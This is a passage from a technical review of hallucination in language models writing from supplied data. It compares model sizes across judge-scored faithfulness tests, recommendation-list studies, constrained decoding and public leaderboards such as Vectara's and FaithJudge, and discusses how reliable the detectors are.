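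| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | 4.84 | 4.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion (17 billion active) | 4.77 | 4.64 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion (4.5 billion effective) | 4.46 | 4.35 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | about 2 billion effective | 4.12 | 3.88 |
| Tiny Aya Global | 3.35 billion | 3.66 | 3.62 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 billion | 3.49 | 3.45 |

Most of the gap between the top and bottom of the table reflects differences in language ability, not faithfulness. The judge gave a score of 1 to any text in the wrong language, however accurate it was. In English, the three smallest models averaged 4.70 and the two largest 4.97. In Upper Sorbian, which has about 25,000 speakers, the averages were 1.43 and 4.85. Upper Sorbian made up a quarter of the texts but accounted for about 73% of the overall gap between the two groups.

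Qwen3 1.7B also scored lower when it was given more facts. Its average fell from 3.69 for a single triple to 3.25 for sets of four to nine, while gpt-oss-120b stayed at about 4.95. In DeepSeek's ratings, every model became less faithful as the sets grew. Even the longest set was shorter than a typical table, so models may be less faithful in reports on larger datasets than these scores suggest.

The judges also labelled the errors they found, and one label covers unsupported information. This is closer to a rate of invention than the overall score is:

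| Models | Kimi K3, range | Kimi K3, average | DeepSeek V4, range | DeepSeek V4, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest | 0.6–0.7% | 0.6% | 3.2–10.7% | 7% |
| Four medium | 1.3–2.4% | 1.6% | 6.9–15.2% | 9% |
| Three smallest | 3.6–12.8% | 7% | 13.0–15.9% | 14% |

Each range covers three rates, one for each group of sets that the models classified as factual, fictional or counterfactual. The averages weight these rates by how often the models chose each label. The medium group includes two models that are small by this report's definition, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B.

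The smallest models added unsupported information most often, whether Kimi or DeepSeek judged the outputs. They did so about 11 times as often as the largest models in Kimi's judgments, but about twice as often in DeepSeek's.

The true rates for the smallest models may be higher than either count. Judges had to record a single error for a text in the wrong language, so an invented fact in the same text could go unrecorded. This would have affected the smallest models most, because they produced most of the wrong-language texts.

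One such model, Tiny Aya, received the false fact that Austria's short name is "PIENAP". It left out the name and used general knowledge instead, writing that Austria, officially the Republic of Austria, is a country in the heart of Europe. In another case it attributed Slovakia's 15 ministries to Slovenia, apparently confusing the two similar names.

### Disbelief in the data

The Austrian example suggests that models might invent more when the supplied facts contradict what they learned in training. Kochelka and colleagues tested this and found only a very small effect. On the 912 sets with all three versions, the average faithfulness score was 4.49 for factual data, 4.46 for fictional data and 4.44 for counterfactual data. Before rounding, counterfactual data scored 0.049 points lower than factual data, or about 1% of the scale.

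Even this small penalty may come from the judge, Kimi. People also scored 648 of the texts, and Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points on factual data but only 0.16 on counterfactual data. That gap of 0.19 is about four times the penalty. If Kimi's scores were skewed as much towards factual data in the full set, this bias could account for the whole penalty.

With DeepSeek as the judge, the penalty was 0.177 points, between three and four times as large. A researcher who had used only DeepSeek could have concluded that models are clearly less faithful to data that contradicts what they have learned. But DeepSeek's scores agreed less closely with human scores than Kimi's did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, DeepSeek scored 0.555 on the 540 texts that Kochelka and colleagues had used to refine the judge's instructions, and 0.350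 on 108 new texts. Kimi scored 0.71 on both. Claude Opus 5 agreed with people more closely than either, but it was too expensive to run on 102,492 texts.

The altered facts might have had little effect because the models did not recognise them as false. To check this, Kochelka and colleagues asked each model to classify every set as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The best model was right 54% of the time. The three smallest were right 33% to 36% of the time, about as often as random guessing.

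As a group, the smallest models scored 3.88 for faithfulness on sets they took to be factual and 3.44 on those they took to be counterfactual. This gap comes partly from combining different models, not just from disbelief. Only Qwen3 1.7B was less faithful to sets it took to be counterfactual than to those it took to be factual. Gemma 4 E2B was more faithful to the counterfactual ones (4.54 against 4.09), and so was Tiny Aya (3.45 against 3.17). Combining models also helps explain the highest rate of unsupported information, 12.8%, which occurred on sets the smallest models took to be fictional. Tiny Aya classified 78% of all sets as fictional and wrote about four-fifths of the texts in that group.

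An explicit warning about conflicts did not help either. In a second run, Kochelka and colleagues told the models that some facts might contradict common knowledge, that every triple was authoritative, and that they should not correct, hedge or refuse. The average score changed by −0.012 points. Nearly 89% of the texts kept the same score, and almost half were identical. Llama 4 Scout's faithfulness fell by 0.188 points, while Gemma 4 E2B's rose by 0.121.

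This null result applies only to adding an extra warning, because the original prompt already told the models to use only the given facts. The penalty was also about 0.05 points, which left very little for the warning to improve. The result does suggest that disbelief did not cause most of the small models' errors on this task. This fits Axelsson and Skantze's finding that GPT-3.5 added information about equally often to real, counterfactual and fictional biographies.

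Individual models can still reject the data. Besides changing the date of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because it predates his birth. Kochelka and colleagues ran the models with reasoning off or at a low setting, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length about whether the data are plausible.

### Checking a trend

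The claim that visits to the six shops "grew steadily" is harder to check automatically than an invented figure. A program that traces every number in a report back to the data would miss the claim, which contains no number, but the four quarterly totals are enough to test it.

The totals are 102, 98, 101 and 99 thousand, so the changes from one quarter to the next are −4, +3 and −2. Steady growth would require three increases, and there is only one. A fitted straight line gives the average direction. Number the quarters 1 to 4, so that their mean is 2.5, and take the mean total of 100. The slope of the line is the sum of the products of the two sets of deviations, divided by the sum of the squared quarter deviations:

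slope = [(−1.5)(2) + (−0.5)(−2) + (0.5)(1) + (1.5)(−1)] / [2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25] = −3 / 5 = −0.6

The line falls by 0.6 thousand visitors per quarter, so the claim of growth is false.

A slope of 0.6 is not enough reason to report that visits are declining. The same four totals can be arranged in 24 orders, and 14 of those give a slope at least that steep, up or down, so shuffling the numbers would usually produce one. The data support the statements "The total was 102 thousand in the first quarter and 99 thousand in the last" and "quarterly totals stayed between 98 and 102 thousand", but four such numbers cannot support "Visits are in decline".

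A caption can get the direction of a trend right but still describe it in a way the data doesn't support. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* includes a series on the number of people vaccinated against COVID-19 per hundred in Thailand. A specially trained small model correctly wrote that the number increased from 0.0 in February 2021 to 79.51 in September 2022. "Increased steadily" would have been wrong, because the figure had already reached 77.36 by the end of March 2022 and rose by only about 2 more in the following six months.

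These captions are the closest that the studies above come to a test of trends. Song and colleagues found fewer errors in captions by larger models:

| Model | Errors per caption (GPT-5.1) | Errors per caption (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.11 | 2.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.20 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.99 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.53 | – |

Gemma 3 showed the same pattern. GPT-5.1 counted an average of 3.14 errors per caption at 1 billion parameters and 0.90 at 27 billion. Three researchers checked 12 of Qwen3 1.7B's captions and found an average of 1.92 errors per caption, close to GPT-5.1's figure for the full set.

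However, these counts combine every kind of error, so a wrong date and an invented rise each count as one incorrect statement. None of the studies above gives a separate rate for invented trends, so their evidence on whether small models invent more of them is indirect. Qwen3 1.7B makes more errors in describing a series than larger models in its family, but it is unknown how many of those errors are false trends.

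### A test with flat data

A flat-data test would measure invented trends directly. The researcher gives the model a series with no trend and asks for a report, so any trend in the report is an error. In the simplest version, the shops have 100 thousand visitors in every quarter. A model that writes "visits grew" has clearly contradicted the data.

A constant series is unrealistic, however, and a model may treat it as a special case. A harder version adds small random changes around the same level. Random numbers sometimes form a trend, so the researcher has to check each series before using it. Four different numbers in random order rise at every step in 1 of 24 possible orders and fall at every step in another, so about 8% of such series move steadily in one direction. With 12 monthly figures this almost never happens, but the series can still have a noticeable slope. The researcher can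 reshuffle the values until the slope is close to zero.

The test also needs series with real trends, because a model that always writes "there was no clear trend" would get a perfect score on flat data alone. Each flat series could be paired with a rising one that has the same total, such as 94, 98, 102 and 106 thousand. The model would earn credit only if it reported growth for the rising series and none for the flat one.

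A model may also report that vaccinations or online sales rose, whatever the figures show, because it learned to associate those subjects with growth in training. Using data about fictional shops reduces this problem, and the researcher can measure it by giving the same flat numbers different labels. If the model reports false growth more often for "online orders" than for "visitors", it is relying partly on those associations.

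The wording of the request should also be varied. "Describe these figures" allows the answer that little changed, whereas "What are the key trends?" implies that there are some. Trying both prompts on the same flat series would show how much the wording contributes to invented trends. Repeating the test with a small model and a larger one from the same family would show the effect of size.

A test for false trends would need a few hundred flat series to detect low error rates. If a model reported no trend in 300 independent flat series, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate of false trends would be about 1%.

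## Choosing from a fixed list

A model that only has to pick items from a list should be unlikely to invent any. To name the three busiest of the six shops, for example, it just has to copy three names. Most research on such tasks is about recommendation, where a model sees what a user has bought or watched and picks or ranks items the user may want next.

Recommendation studies use two set-ups. In one, the prompt lists the candidates, so choosing anything else breaks the instruction. In the other, the model must name items from a catalogue it can't see. If it then recommends a real toy that the retailer doesn't stock, it has made an error, but it had no list to check. Papers often call both errors hallucinations, but only the first set-up tests whether a model keeps to supplied data.

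### Twenty candidates in the prompt

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Utility*, gave language models a user's history and 20 candidates, which were the item the user chose next and 19 random ones. They did this for 1,000 users in each of four datasets. A program then looked up every recommended title, ignoring case, spaces and symbols. The table shows the share of titles it could not find.

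| Model | Beauty products | Sports goods | Films | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 12.0% | 20.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.9% | 13.3% | 42.5% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.4% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The Llama 3.1 8B figures come from a separate experiment on fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Even then, a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate. Qwen2 7B averaged 2.0% across the four datasets, while Llama 3 70B, with ten times as many parameters, averaged 2.6%. Fine-tuning also cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate on films from 42.5% to 0.1% without making the model larger, although its rate on beauty products fell only to 6.4%.

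These percentages only approximate invention rates. The program compared titles with the whole catalogue of 3,416 films, not with the 20 candidates, so a model that ignored the candidates and recommended a famous film from elsewhere in the catalogue would have passed. But the program also counted a candidate's title as non-existent if the model left out part of it or got a bottle size wrong.

Some of the unrecognised titles were evidently garbled versions of the correct title. When Jiang and colleagues replaced each one with the most similar title in the film catalogue, the share of users whose next film was in the model's top five rose from 32.7% to 40.1% for Mistral and from 62.0% to 67.7% for Claude 3 Haiku.

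Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tapping the Potential of Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, also put 20 candidates in the prompt but asked models to return all of them in a new order. They measured how often the item the user actually chose next appeared anywhere in the reply. This detects omissions and not inventions, but it does show how well a model can reproduce a list:

| Model | Films | Books |
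|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat 7B | 79.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 2 chat 70B | 95.5% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 99.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99.5% | 98.5% |

Larger models in the same family dropped fewer items, although Llama 3 8B did better on books than the much larger Llama 2 model.

In two of the failures that Xu and colleagues describe, the model added books to the list. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, returned 27 books instead of 20. It left out three candidates and added ten books from the user's purchase history, so it mixed up two lists in the prompt but made up no titles. ChatGLM3, with 6 billion parameters, put a book the user had already bought at the top, left out the one the user chose next, and added two Chinese books that were not among the candidates. Only the small model added titles that were in neither the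 candidate list nor the purchase history, but Xu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often either model does this.

### Catalogues the model cannot see

In *SRBench* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues gave models a user's history and asked them to predict the ID numbers of the next items. The prompt stated the range of valid IDs, for example 1 to 1,682 for films, but listed no candidates. The table shows the share of predicted IDs that did not exist, first with the full history in the prompt and then with only the last five items.

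| Model | Films | Beauty products | Local businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.02% / 0.07% | 0.93% / 0.03% | 0.02% / 0.03% |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.02% / 0.07% | 0.03% / 7.44% | 0.09% / 0.22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.02% / 0.00% | 0.07% / 0.10% | 0.15% / 0.48% |
| Grok-3 | 2.14% / 1.96% | 0.57% / 0.75% | 2.36% / 1.35% |
| GLM-3-turbo | 0.01% / 0.03% | 10.88% / 16.58% | 0.81% / 0.69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.03% / 0.08% | 1.03% / 0.14% | 17.52% / 0.06% |

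The two Llama models, which ran locally, almost never gave items outside the supplied set, with one exception for beauty products. Some commercial models gave such items much more often. Li and colleagues report no fine-tuning of the Llama models, so training on the catalogue does not seem to explain their low rates. They don't give the models' sizes, so the comparison can't show an effect of size.

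A low rate of invented items is easy to achieve in this test, because any whole number in the range usually counts as valid, and the prompt contains an example with five valid numbers. On films, the Llama models stayed within the catalogue, but their five predictions included the user's next film only about 0.4% of the time, close to the 0.3% expected from picking five of the 1,682 numbers at random.

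Errors in reading the replies may also have affected the smallest rates. A program treated the numbers in each reply as item IDs. Li and colleagues checked 1,000 of GPT-4.1's replies by hand and found that the program had misread five. With five IDs per reply, the program misread at least 0.1% of the IDs, which is close to GPT-4.1's entire rate of 0.15% on the same dataset.

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four large models for ten recommendations by name, again without showing them the catalogue. The share of names outside the catalogue was 0.6% to 2.7% for films, 12% to 39% for local businesses and 49% to 61% for toys. Ravikumar suggests that the models had memorised film titles, which appear all over the web, but not the names of obscure toys. Because the models were large and had no list to follow, these rates are weak evidence about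 "use only these data" tasks. The study is more useful for its findings on how to count invented names.

### Deciding whether a name is on the list

A model may write a name differently from how it appears in the list. For example, the film catalogue contains "Seven (a.k.a. Se7en) (1995)", but a model may write "Se7en", which an exact comparison would count as an invention. Researchers therefore often use fuzzy matching, which accepts names that are similar enough.

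Ravikumar checked several matching rules against 201 names that a person had labelled by hand. For 78 of these, the catalogue was Amazon's toys. The published error figures imply the following invention rates on those 78 names:

| How the names were checked | Counted as outside the catalogue |
|---|---|
| Exact match, after standardising accents and similar characters | 95% |
| Fuzzy match that takes length into account | 90% |
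| Judge model | 54% |
| Person | 53% |
| Fuzzy match that ignores extra words | 24% |

Ravikumar describes the last rule as the most common in this research. It gives a perfect score if all the words of one name appear in the other. With the six shops, it would accept an invented "Old Mill Garden Centre" because the list contains "Mill".

The table gives each rule only eight possible matches per name. In practice, researchers compare each name with the whole catalogue, 890,874 toys in this case, so a false match is much more likely. Used that way, the most common rule matched 93.8% of the Amazon recommendations to the catalogue, while the estimate from the human labels was 48.9%. The invention rate was therefore about 6% by the rule and 51% by the human labels. Ravikumar found that the choice between plausible rules could change the rate more than tenfold for the same model outputs.

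The F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, would not have revealed the problem. It combines the share of accepted names that are in the catalogue with the share of catalogue names that are accepted. A rule that accepts every name scores 0.78 out of 1 on the 201 names, even though it would always give an invention rate of zero. Ravikumar instead chose the judge model because its errors nearly cancelled out. It wrongly accepted 8 names and wrongly rejected 16, so its count of names in the catalogue was 8 too low, or 4% of 201. The overall rate is therefore more reliable than any single verdict.

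Ravikumar also asked the models to rate their confidence in each recommendation from 0 to 100. The average rating was between 67 and 86 for every combination of model and catalogue, while the share of recommended names that were in the catalogue ranged from 39% to 99%. Discarding the recommendations with the lowest confidence reduced the invention rate by at most 1.65 percentage points.

### Allowing only names on the list

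Constrained decoding prevents a model from naming an item that is not on a list. At each step, the software blocks every token that would not continue a permitted name.

Suppose the user asks which of the six shops had the fewest visitors. The correct answer is Bridge, with 45 thousand. The software first arranges the permitted names in a tree, with one token at each branch. If the model writes "Market" as the tokens "M" and "arket", and "Mill" as "M" and "ill", the two names share a first branch. The other four shops each have their own first branch.

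The model then computes its usual probabilities for the first token. The software sets the probability of every token outside the tree to zero, which is called masking. It divides each remaining probability by their sum so that they again add up to 1:

P′(token) = P(token) / (sum of P over all permitted tokens)

With made-up probabilities, the first step might look like this:

| First token | Model's probability | After masking and rescaling |
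|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.50 | 0 |
| M | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Bridge | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Park | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Harbour | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Station | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0 |

The probabilities of the permitted tokens add up to 0.45, so the probability of "M" becomes 0.20/0.45, or 0.44. "M" is now the most probable token, but without the mask the model would probably have written "Castle", which is not on the list.

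For the second token, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "useum", 0.30 to "ill" and 0.10 to "arket". The list has no Museum, so the software blocks "useum" and rescales the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. The model writes "Mill", and the software then lets it end the name.

"Mill" is on the list, but it is the wrong answer. Before masking, the model gave it a probability of 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, lower than the 0.15 it gave "Bridge", another listed shop. "M" ranked highest at the first step only because the model favoured "Museum". *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) cites earlier research showing that constrained decoding can distort a model's probabilities in this way.

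Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, built a system called RecLM on Llama 3 8B. They trained the model to write a special marker before each recommended item. The marker switches on the constraint, and a second marker at the end of the name switches it off, so the model can write freely in between. They tested it on three catalogues that the models could not see. The table gives the share of recommendations outside the catalogue:

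| Model | Video games | Films and TV | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 61.2% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3% | 52.5% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, told to write the marker | 2.6% | 11.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned, no constraint | 1.8% | 17.5% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned, with constraint | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the constraint or extra training, GPT-4o and the small Llama model did about equally badly. The zero in the last row comes from the constraint, since the fine-tuned model without it still named items outside the catalogue. However, the constraint only works if the model writes the marker. In a separate test, the version that was only told to write markers wrote the correct number in 40% to 72% of its replies, while the trained version always did.

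A rate of zero guarantees that the items exist, but not that they are good choices. Adding the constraint to the fine-tuned model raised the share of ten-item lists that contained the user's next choice from 7.3% to 7.5% for video games, from 13.3% to 14.0% for films and from 4.0% to 5.8% for toys. Most lists still missed the user's next choice, but that choice is hard to predict, and a miss is not evidence that the model made a false statement.

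The constraint can also force the model to invent an answer. If the user asks which shop opened in 1994, the list has no answer, but the software permits only the six names, so whichever one the model writes will be an unsupported claim about a real shop. Adding "none" to the tree lets the model abstain, though it may still choose a shop. The constraint also leaves the rest of the text unchecked, so a report could name Harbour correctly and then make up a claim that its customers spent an average of 14 dollars.

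### Asking for ten items from six

An over-request test asks for more items than the list contains, to measure how strongly the requested number leads a model to go beyond its data. If a user asks for the ten busiest shops and the list has only six, a correct response lists the six and stops, preferably noting that there are no more. A model may instead fill the remaining places by repeating shops, adding entries of the wrong kind, such as "First quarter", or inventing shops, such as "Castle".

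Most earlier versions of the test supplied no list. Ivgi and colleagues asked models for 25 items from memory when far fewer existed. *HALoGEN* (2025) includes similar requests, such as asking for more US states beginning with a given letter than exist.

Barali and Paudel asked eight models of 0.8 to 32 billion parameters to extract items from 558 emails, receipts, job advertisements and other real texts. Each text contained zero to six of the requested items. The prompts asked for one, three or five items, or gave no number. Some stated the number in a schema, which software developers often use to describe the required output format. In some runs the schema was only part of the prompt, while in others the software enforced it, so the model could not end the list before reaching that number.

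For texts with fewer items than the prompt requested, the share of lists that were too long depended heavily on the request:

| Request | Lists with more entries than true items |
|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% |
| "Up to" a number, in words | 42.7% |
| Minimum number shown in the schema | 55.4% |
| Minimum number enforced by the software | 90.1% |
| Minimum number enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

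Models often listed too many items even when they weren't asked for a specific number, so the request doesn't explain all of the excess. But on texts where a model had listed exactly the right number of items without being given a target, showing it a minimum made about 35% of its lists too long.

Most of the padding was not made up. In one example, an email contained one request, but the schema required at least three. Qwen3.5 9B returned the request, a sentence from the email that asked for nothing, and the email's sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". A check that each entry occurs in the source would miss about half of the added entries.

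Small models did not pad their lists more than large ones. Showing a minimum in the prompt lengthened lists by an average of 0.62 entries for Qwen3.5 9B, 1.24 for Qwen3.5 27B and 1.68 for Gemma 4 31B, the largest increase. The two smallest models, Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, were the only ones without a clear increase, and the 0.8B model's lists became shorter. That is weak evidence that the smallest models pad less, because one of the two often failed to produce a readable list. The larger models may have added more items only because they were better at following the part of the prompt that asked for them.

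Telling the models to list whatever was available if there were too few items removed the average increase, but the models then missed more of the true items. Some software sends a short list back to the model with an error message. For Qwen3.5 9B, this raised the share of padded lists from 10% to 69%.

Counting six names in a list is easier than finding the requests in an email, so models might pad a list of shops less often than a list of requests. But if the software allows only those six names and requires at least ten entries, the model has to repeat names and cannot respond correctly.

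## Public leaderboards and a phone feature that summarises text

Public leaderboards repeat the same test as new models come out, so they cover far more model sizes and families than most experiments, which test a group of models once. Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software, runs the best-known leaderboard for supplied text. It ranks models by how often they add or distort something when summarising a passage.

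### How Vectara scores a summary

Vectara asks each model to summarise a passage using only the information in it. A detector called HHEM then scores the summary against the passage from 0 to 1. Vectara counts a summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries counted this way. Each such summary counts once, whether it has one wrong date or an invented paragraph. The rate includes contradictions of the passage as well as inventions.

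HHEM is a classifier, a model trained only to sort texts into categories, and it is much smaller than most of the models it checks. The open version has 110 million parameters.

Vectara changed the test in late 2025. The old version used 1,000 short documents, mostly news articles, and compared models on the 831 that all of them had summarised. The new version has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. Its prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, and limits each summary to 20% of the original's length.

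### Sizes within a family

The old test offers the better comparison of sizes, because Vectara ran it on nearly complete families. These are hallucination rates from Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2025), as of August that year, with models grouped by billions of parameters:

| Family | Under 1 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 7–8 | 12–14 | 27–32 | 70–72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 25.2% | 15.8% | 7.0% | 2.8% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
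| Qwen3 | 3.7% | 4.4% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.8% | – |
| Gemma 3 | – | 5.3% | 3.7% | – | 2.8% | 3.0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | – | 20.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% | – | – | 5.0% |

In the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, model size made a large difference up to about 7 billion parameters and little after that. With 831 documents, the margin of error for the gap between two rates of 3% to 4% is nearly 2 percentage points, so the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's lead over the 72-billion-parameter one could be due to chance.

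The Qwen3 models have similar rates to one another. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, has a rate of 3.7%, while the Qwen2.5 model of about the same size has a rate of 25.2%. Their summaries were of similar length, at 65 and 73 words. The newer generation of training therefore lowered the smallest Qwen model's rate as much as a roughly tenfold increase in size had in the older family.

A model that rarely hallucinates when summarising short news articles may still do so often when describing data. Qwen3 1.7B hallucinated in 4.4% of its summaries in Vectara's test, but when it described people and places from a few Wikidata facts, GPT-5.1 flagged uncheckable statements in 31% of its texts. Some of that gap may come from the use of different judges.

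The new test changed the ranking. At its launch, Vectara reported a rate of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lightest model in its family, and 13.6% for the newer and more capable Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 was above 10%, although its high-effort version had a rate of 1.4% on the old test, half of Flash-Lite's rate on that test. Google and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of these models. Vectara also ranked "small" models separately, but that group includes models with up to 32 billion parameters.

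Several of the models above 10% on the new test were reasoning models. Results on the old test suggest that reasoning does not always raise the rate. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained from its V3 model to reason at length, had a rate of 14.3%, against 3.9% for V3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 4.5% with reasoning and 4.4% without it.

### Short summaries, copied sentences and refusals

A model can earn a low rate without being good at keeping to the facts. One way is to write less, since every extra statement is another chance to make an error. If the chance of an error is the same for every word, a model with rate *r* at an average length of *l* words would have this rate at *L* words:

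1 − (1 − *r*)^(*L*/*l*)

Vectara's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?*, which Intel republished on its site, reported that Intel's small model, Neural Chat 7B, had a hallucination rate of 2.8%, lower than GPT-4's 3%. This is a vendors' claim, since Intel had a model to promote and Vectara had a leaderboard to promote.

Later data partly support this. By August 2025, the rates were 2.6% for a version of Intel's model and 1.8% for GPT-4. On 831 documents, that is about 22 bad summaries against 15, a difference that could be due to chance. But Intel's model averaged 60.7 words per summary and GPT-4 averaged 81.1. At GPT-4's length, the formula gives Intel's model a rate of 1 − 0.974^(81.1/60.7), or about 3.5%, nearly twice GPT-4's. The formula's assumption is crude, because some sentences are harder to get right than others. Models that write short summaries can also have high rates. Google's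 older Flan-T5-large averaged only 21 words per summary and had a rate of 18.3%.

Intel built its model on Mistral 7B. A later version of Mistral 7B, trained by Mistral itself, had a rate of 9.5%, so the good result is probably due more to Intel's training and to short summaries than to anything about models of that size.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that a model could also avoid hallucinations by copying part or all of the article. A report on the six shops that just repeated the six rows would score perfectly. It would be a poor report, but a user who cares only about accuracy might prefer it to a fluent one with an invented trend.

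Refusals can also lower a model's hallucination rate, because the new test counts only the articles that the model summarised. For this reason, Vectara also publishes an answer rate, and its launch chart of the 25 best models left out any that answered less than 95% of the time.

### How far to trust the detector

A change of detector can create or remove an effect of size. In November 2023, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) showed almost no difference between the three Llama 2 models. By August 2025, with a newer version of HHEM, the smallest had almost twice the rate of the largest:

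| Model | November 2023 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |

The 7B and 70B models each have the same average summary length on both dates, to a tenth of a word, so Vectara seems to have rescored the same summaries. The newer detector found many more problems in the 7B model's summaries.

FaithBench (2024), which Vectara researchers helped create, tested detectors directly. People labelled ten models' summaries of each of 75 articles from the leaderboard. FaithBench used articles on which detectors had often disagreed, so these are hard cases. The best detectors then available were right only about 50% of the time.

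Tamber and colleagues later tested newer detectors on FaithBench. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries flagged and the share of good summaries passed. Random guessing scores 50%. The open version of HHEM scored 52.6% when it judged whole summaries and 66.7% when it checked them claim by claim. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 68.8%, the best result from a language model given no examples. HHEM was at an extra disadvantage because its disagreements with other detectors had helped determine which articles were included.

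A comparison of Qwen2.5 models from late 2025 illustrates the problem. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, used HHEM to score summaries by ten models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters or so. Their hallucination score is 1 minus the average HHEM score, so lower is better:

| Model | Hallucination score | Summaries below 0.5 | Vectara's rate |
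|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.36 | 45% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.40 | 46% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.30 | 35% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.27 | 32% | 2.8% |

The larger models did better in both tests, but from the smallest model to the largest, the share of failed summaries fell by less than a third in one test and by almost nine-tenths in the other. Results for other model families also differed. Gemma 7B did best of the ten models in the comparison by Zhang, Wang and Meng, but its failure rate on Vectara's leaderboard was 14.8%, about five times that of Qwen2.5 7B.

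The detector may be part of the explanation. Zhang, Wang and Meng found that HHEM caught only 32.2% of the hallucinated summaries in a separate labelled set and wrongly flagged 20.6% of the sound ones. A detector with those error rates would flag 20.6% of the summaries by a perfect model and 32.2% of those by a model that always hallucinated, so even a huge difference between models would look small. These rates cannot apply exactly to the Qwen summaries, since HHEM flagged up to 46% of them. Zhang, Wang and Meng attribute the missed errors to scoring each summary as a whole, which can leave a false sentence undetected among many accurate ones.

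### FaithJudge and the reports on businesses

Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge to improve on HHEM. The judge model is given the summary it has to check, along with other models' summaries of the same article in which people have marked the errors. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. FaithJudge's ranking of the ten FaithBench models was also closer to the human ranking than that of Vectara's leaderboard. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge put 6 in the opposite order from the human labels, compared with 16 for Vectara's leaderboard and an average of 22.5 for a random ranking.

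FaithJudge is weakest at catching details that a model adds from memory, such as the Harbour shop's opening date. The FaithBench annotators labelled such errors "benign". FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors but only 34 of the 84 with benign ones.

The FaithJudge leaderboard includes a task much closer to writing up a dataset. Models write an overview of a business from its record on Yelp, a review site, supplied in JSON. The table shows the share of responses with a hallucination for some of the twelve models that Tamber and colleagues list:

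| Model | Hard summaries (FaithBench) | Other summaries | Questions about passages | Business overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 13% | 12% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 9% | 4% | 22% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 44% | 8% | 4% | 25% |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 43% | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

The two Llama models each had errors in 32 of the 72 hard summaries. On the business overviews, the 8-billion-parameter model had errors in 77 of 150 and the 70-billion-parameter model in 33. That gap of 29 percentage points is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error is about 10 points. It would have been hard to predict from Vectara's summaries, where the same two models had error rates of 5.4% and 4.0%.

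This is some of the best evidence that small models do worse at writing from records, but it covers only one small model. Llama 3.3 is also a later release than Llama 3.1, so its training may account for part of the difference. The absolute rates overstate how often the models would err in ordinary use, because Tamber and colleagues kept only records on which at least one of six earlier models had made an error. They also counted invalid responses as hallucinations.

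The counts also do not separate contradictions from inventions. In tests by Song and colleagues, larger Qwen3 models made far fewer contradictions than smaller ones, but only somewhat fewer uncheckable statements. If the Llama models follow the same pattern, most of the 29-point gap comes from misread fields, and a smaller part from details not in the record.

### FACTS Grounding

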